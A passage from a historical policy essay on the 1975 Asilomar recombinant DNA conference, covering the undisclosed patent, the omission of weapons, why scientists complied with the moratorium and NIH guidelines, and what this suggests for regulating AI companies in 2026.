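Boyer and Cohen disliked the conference for other reasons. Boyer called it "a nightmare", and Cohen said that people who disagreed were afraid to say so. Henry Bourne, who wrote a history of this research at UCSF, suggested that even the consensus came from fear. A show of hands in front of senior colleagues may well have pressured people. But some dissenters did speak up. According to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Watson heckled that nobody could even measure the risks. And if Cohen was right, the pressure pushed people towards more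 caution. Such pressure is a real fault in a scientific meeting, but it would not have stopped the group from halting dangerous work.

### The patent

Boyer and Cohen also had an interest that most participants did not know about. In November 1974, four months after both signed the letter calling for the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on their method of making recombinant DNA. According to Yi, a Stanford official reported in February 1975 that people were discussing how the application would look to other scientists when the university's own researchers were advising them to "go slow".

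Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), an article in *Nature*, retells the story of the conference, including the money and weapons that had been left out. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* summarizes his account. Berg found out about the patent application before the conference and kept quiet. If the news had spread, the conference would have looked like a way to agree on some rules, lift the moratorium and start making money. Cobb writes elsewhere that Berg was horrified. At least one of Cohen's collaborators knew about the patent and asked him about it at the conference, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

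Cohen had written just before the conference that he would not gain personally. The patent eventually earned about $255 million, which the Emerald says went to the two universities and the two inventors.

Grace discusses careers and the fear of regulation but not the patent, and she describes commercial involvement as low at first. Her account of commercial interests needs revising, but the patent is weak evidence that anyone wrote the safety rules for profit. Berg had no share in it and had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen, who did have a share, voted against the organizers' statement. The main fault was that participants judged a plan for self-regulation without knowing who might profit from the research.

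### The excluded subject of weapons

Krimsky objected mainly that the agenda was too narrow. The organizers left out deliberate misuse, the genetic engineering of humans, and commercial applications, and they invited nobody to represent environmental interests. He argued that such a meeting could supply at best one part of what policymakers needed. Yi adds that the organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but decided against it after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the research.

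Baltimore announced in his opening remarks that the conference would not cover weapons, even though he called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". The plasmid group had wanted the conference to call for a treaty against using altered microbes for any military purpose. The organizers left this out of their statement and used Berg's compromise about forbidden experiments instead. Cobb also points out the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who would have been an obvious person to invite because he had helped persuade President Nixon to end the American biological weapons program.

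By the time of the conference, the Soviet Union had already started a secret program, called FERMENT, to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. Members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it and hid this. So the verdict that the danger was not real applies only to accidents. Grace acknowledges this limit and mentions the Soviet work in a note. But she relies on Baltimore's opinion that natural organisms still make more promising weapons, and concludes that recombinant DNA has not made biological warfare much more dangerous. Cobb writes that the Soviet Union used the technique successfully.

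A debate at Asilomar would probably not have stopped the Soviet program. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, so it had already agreed to a ban on such weapons. Baltimore took up the question with American arms control officials soon after the conference, and in 1980 the members of the convention agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. The participants did lose a chance to consider misuse while the technique was new.

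Grace also says the conference probably drew attention away from natural bioweapons. Her source, Baltimore, does not quite support this. He told her that attention had probably shifted to artificial organisms because of recombinant DNA research in general. He did not attribute the shift to the conference, and a meeting that refused to discuss weapons seems an unlikely cause.

### Public trust and safer laboratories

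Berg thought that the scientists' greatest achievement was gaining the public's trust by drawing attention to the risks of their own work. Evidence from the following years casts doubt on his view. Fredrickson describes "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" before society and biomedical science were reconciled. Distillations magazine quotes a letter to a senator, apparently from Berg, that calls the whole exercise "nightmarish and disastrous". An official at the National Science Foundation recalled Singer saying that she would not touch another public policy issue for a hundred years.

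The conference's reputation has since recovered. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) describes the conference as a "near-mythic" model of scientists governing themselves and winning public trust. But later admiration does not show that the public trusted the scientists in 1975, and the public might have trusted them less if it had known about the patent.

The benefit to laboratory safety is easier to believe. Peterson (2010) writes in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that in 1970 the government set mandatory safety standards for only three main kinds of research, those involving radioactive materials, tumor viruses and human subjects. Other scientists largely ran their laboratories as they liked. Fredrickson remembers researchers handling viruses on open tables, and centrifuges surrounded by a mist of *E. coli*.

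Berg and Church both told Grace that better physical containment was one of the most important results of Asilomar. Church said it also helped people who worked with natural pathogens, which were more dangerous than anything recombinant. Some of this might have happened anyway, because NIH had already set up a biohazards committee and reviewers were flagging grants that involved tumor viruses. Neither man gave figures for how many infections the better containment prevented, and Berg said he could not claim that the guidelines had saved anyone's life.

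## Why scientists complied, and whether AI companies would

Scientists obeyed the moratorium and the NIH Guidelines for different reasons. Those who broke the moratorium risked only their colleagues' disapproval, while a laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grants. AI companies could also rely on peer disapproval to enforce a moratorium, but they have no equivalent to the threat of losing grants.

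### Colleagues first, then a funder

No law or contract backed the moratorium. Berg's committee had little more than the National Academy's name and space in leading journals. Most of Grace's evidence that everyone complied comes from the organizers, but in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, an outside review written for the US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan also found no known violation.

Still, the moratorium was a modest test of compliance, because it was short and partial, and everyone knew a conference was coming. The pressure to comply was also partly formal. On the day Berg announced the moratorium, the director of NIH promised prompt action on the committee's recommendations. A biologist considering carrying on would have known that the agency paying for the work had sided with the committee.

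The guidelines had much stronger backing. Baltimore told Grace that NIH then supplied more than 90 percent of research money. Two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, followed its lead, so a biologist who disliked the rules had almost no other source of funding.

This worked even on people who did not believe in the danger. Charles Thomas of Harvard sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines but called the hazards "imaginary". When an environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments, his recombinant DNA grants stopped for five months. According to Cook-Deegan, none of the researchers in his laboratory told investigators that he had ever broken the safety rules.

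Asilomar was partly self-regulation, since scientists wrote most of the rules, but a government agency enforced them through public funding.

AI companies have no equivalent of the NIH. They get enormous sums from investors and customers instead. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) put the company's share sale at about $81 billion. No single investor can set safety rules for the whole industry. The makers of advanced chips may come closest, since every leading developer needs their chips, but they earn more when developers train more.

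### Companies that NIH could not punish

Private biotechnology companies are a better comparison, because the guidelines did not bind them. Berg told Grace that they nevertheless conformed more closely than almost any university. Their plants and laboratories were in the middle of towns, and he thought neighbors would have picketed and closed a company that ignored the rules. Companies could also afford secure buildings. For the first five or ten years, there was also less work to restrain, because most companies employed nobody who knew the technique.

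Patent licensing offered another form of control. Cohen said in 1976 that Stanford would require companies licensing its patented method to follow the NIH rules. But Yi found little evidence that this requirement regulated the technology in practice.

Genentech, which Boyer founded with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, found a way around the rules. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one, so he hired chemists to build the gene artificially. The guidelines did not cover this method because they were meant to address the unknown fragments that might come along with natural DNA. The workaround also removed the hazard that worried NIH. Genentech used a safer method because of the rules, and it still won the race to make human insulin.

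AI companies also care about their reputations and can afford precautions, but it is less clear that the safer way of training a model will also be the faster one. Companies may need only a slight push from a rule to adopt a safer method that works about as well, but bad publicity may not be enough to persuade them if the method delays them by months.

### What the known breaches reveal

Cook-Deegan counts two known breaches of the guidelines. One is Ullrich's work on the rat insulin gene at UCSF, which used an uncertified plasmid. Another young researcher there, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid for the rat growth hormone gene. News of NIH's decisions often traveled by telephone, and Ullrich heard about the decision on this plasmid third-hand. His group was also racing Walter Gilbert's at Harvard.

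The mistake seems to have been honest, but the laboratory was not open about it. Its leaders announced the cloning of the gene at a press conference in May 1977 without mentioning the breach, which the journal *Science* exposed on September 30. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) then reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realized their error. In fact, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19. A laboratory meeting had discussed the problem six weeks earlier, though NIH did not confirm it to the laboratory's director until March 1. Investigations by NIH and the university led to no further action. The plasmid turned out to be safer than the alternatives, and NIH certified it in July.

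The other breach was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. Four outside experts had told UCLA that the experiment was premature, and Cline had promised the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. He lost several grants and his position as department chair, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new grant applications. NIH could punish him for something he had done abroad because he still needed its funding.

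Rumors and reporters brought both cases to light, so there may have been others. Competition played a part in both. Cline, for example, had resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from rivals. "Universal compliance" may be accurate for the moratorium, but it is too strong for the rules that followed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses this weakness for AI. It protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The UCSF laboratory kept quiet for months although biologists also had a duty to report problems. But a whistleblower there would have had no comparable law to rely on.

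### The fear of being sued

On the last evening of the 1975 conference, Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for an invitation, told the scientists that they and their institutions could be sued if recombinant DNA hurt someone. Department of Labor inspectors could also visit their laboratories without warning and impose fines. Dworkin later wrote that this would have been obvious to lawyers but shocked the scientists. Berg considered the session a turning point. Robert Sinsheimer was disturbed that his colleagues seemed more worried about paying damages than about giving someone cancer.

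Dworkin's talk probably contributed to the next morning's lopsided vote. But by then scientists had already observed the moratorium for seven months and the working groups had drafted their proposals, so the talk cannot explain either.

AI companies will not be shocked in the same way, because they employ lawyers and people already sue them. Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that a group of nonprofits is asking a court to block work on the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). If the nonprofits won, the court order would matter a great deal, and much more than fines do. The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation costs at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of any covered developer's annual revenue.

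Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the harm gets worse, because a company can lose no more than it owns. The threat of damages gives it little more reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over than one that would bankrupt it once. Universities in 1975 had the same limit, but Dworkin's audience was thinking about its own laboratories and jobs.

### Cambridge, Congress and the threat of law

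Many scientists supported the guidelines because they expected something worse from politicians. Brenner warned attendees that the government would step in if they did nothing. In 1976 Singer wrote that she and her colleagues were trying to stop any interest in legislation, which she thought would be inflexible.

The threat of outside regulation was real. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held hearings on recombinant DNA. Singer defended the NIH rules at the hearings, but the council banned the research for three months and then extended the ban to six months. It also set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. The council lifted the ban early in 1977.

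By that March, Congress was considering two bills, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. People in Washington were arguing about what a law would contain, not whether it would pass. Berg remembered an Arkansas senator calling the research "the most dangerous work ever undertaken in this country".

No bill became law. Berg attributed this to money, saying that the founding of Genentech and its first sale of stock "obliterated the concerns". The dates do not fit very well, because Genentech was a year old when the debate in Congress peaked, and it first sold stock to the public in 1980, after the push for a law had faded. A weaker version of his claim is more plausible. Genentech announced in December 1977 that bacteria had made a human hormone, and human insulin followed in September 1978, so the benefits became easier to see just as Congress was losing interest.

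Cook-Deegan gives several other reasons. Evidence was growing that accidents were unlikely, NIH had added non-scientists to its advisory committee, and biologists lobbied hard. He also thinks news of the UCSF breach in spring 1977 might have produced a stricter law. If so, scientists kept their freedom partly because the public did not know that some of them had broken the rules.

AI companies already face legislation, not just the threat of it. Besides the laws in California and New York, Illinois has passed SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Congress may act too. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that the Democrats' midterm victory had made strong AI legislation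 much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

But the state laws in force or about to take effect mostly make companies publish their own safety frameworks, whereas NIH told biologists what kind of laboratory an experiment needed and which experiments were forbidden. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it may satisfy much of what these laws require.

The federal arrangement is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what the audits should check. No one can take away a grant if a company falls short. The companies will probably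 keep their commitments as long as they expect Congress to impose something tougher if they don't.

### A small field with fierce competition

The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would by then be much harder to reach, because the field had grown and commercial competition had intensified. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* also lists a small field among the conditions that make self-governance more likely, along with obvious risks, a government that looks ready to step in, and support from prominent scientists and gatekeepers such as journals. The study covers only six cases, including Asilomar, so it adds little independent support.

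Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so the prospects for compliance look fairly good on numbers alone. The problem is competition between those companies. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) noted that the model was Google DeepMind's fourth in seven weeks.

One company, Anthropic, has slowed down anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continue. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

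The 1974 moratorium achieved more because rivals stopped together, so a biologist who waited did not fall behind them. Anthropic's delay shows that a company will voluntarily give something up, but not whether the others would join in, or whether Anthropic would wait seven months if they refused.

### The press and the scientific agenda

Two more of the causes Grace lists help explain why scientists agreed, but not why they obeyed the rules afterwards. Berg thought the journalists at the conference kept it from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to live with. He and Baltimore also thought the conference succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. They thought later meetings on embryonic stem cells failed because people disagreed about religion and ethics, which no experiment could settle.

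By this reasoning, AI companies might agree on how to secure a model or which dangerous abilities to test for. They are much less likely to agree on who should control very powerful systems or how much unemployment is acceptable. But a meeting that left out those questions would repeat the omission that Krimsky criticized in Asilomar.

### Who should write the rules?

Whether Asilomar is a good precedent depends partly on what one thinks of experts regulating themselves. Grace described the advantages scientists saw in self-regulation but did not say whether scientists or governments should regulate such research.

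The advantage of expert guidelines is that experts know more about the work and can change a guideline more easily than a legislature can change a law. Cook-Deegan gives an example from gene therapy. American guidelines said that the RAC would "not at present" consider changes to human DNA that children would inherit, while German law made such changes a crime. In 1995 researchers proposed using another woman's egg to help women with a mitochondrial disease have healthy children. The method would probably have counted as a crime in Germany, and only parliament could have changed that, whereas the RAC could have dropped a sentence from its guidelines. But guidelines don't always change quickly, and NIH was slow to relax its first ones.

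The case against self-regulation is that the experts have a stake in the answer and decide which questions count. Hurlbut argues that Asilomar's real legacy is this approach rather than any particular rule. Yi lists him among the critics who think the participants treated the subject too narrowly, as a matter of technical risk.

In Cambridge, the public did get involved. Scientists had feared that outsiders would cripple the research, but Scheffler (2025) found that the local debates and rules around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry there instead of hindering it. The area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. This is only one region, and its universities would have attracted companies anyway, but it is evidence against the idea that public involvement inevitably leads to a ban.

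### Later meetings at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, invited AI researchers and others to Asilomar. They produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, one of which is that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. In March 2023 the institute asked laboratories in an open letter to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, but no leading company did.

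Critics see this as a repeat of 1975, with an invitation-only meeting, a set of principles, and then a call for a pause while experts work out the rules. They object that it again let a selected group define the problem. That seems fair, but it does not explain why the 2017 principles had so little force. The 1975 statement assigned precautions to particular experiments, and NIH could enforce them. The 2017 principles were too general to show clearly when a company had broken one, and no funder required them.

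Biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. According to Cobb, the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy organized the meeting, which brought together 300 people from six continents. This time the program included biological weapons and AI. The participants wrote a series of reports on five themes, but they did not agree on a single set of rules or call a new moratorium. Marken explains in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 approach no longer covers everything, partly because it largely equated safety with keeping organisms inside a laboratory, which doesn't help with crops or microbes that people intend to release. Marken, who helped run the discussions on this theme, leaves open which framework would be better.

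### Grace on slowing AI

In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace argued that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down, and that societies often hold back technologies that look valuable. She cites Asilomar only as one entry in a list that also includes nuclear power and human cloning. The entry mentions the moratorium and the guidelines that followed, including the ban on certain experiments, but does not discuss why scientists complied.

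Her more important argument is that competition over AI need not be an ordinary arms race, in which each side does better by building the weapon whatever the other side does. If an AI system is likely to kill everyone, including the people who build it, then building it first is not an advantage. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), an essay for Time, Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may drown everybody, and sprinting to get ahead of a less careful person does not help much.

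The argument works only on companies that think the danger is large and that their own efforts would not reduce it much. A company that believes it is much more careful than its rivals may still want to develop the technology first.
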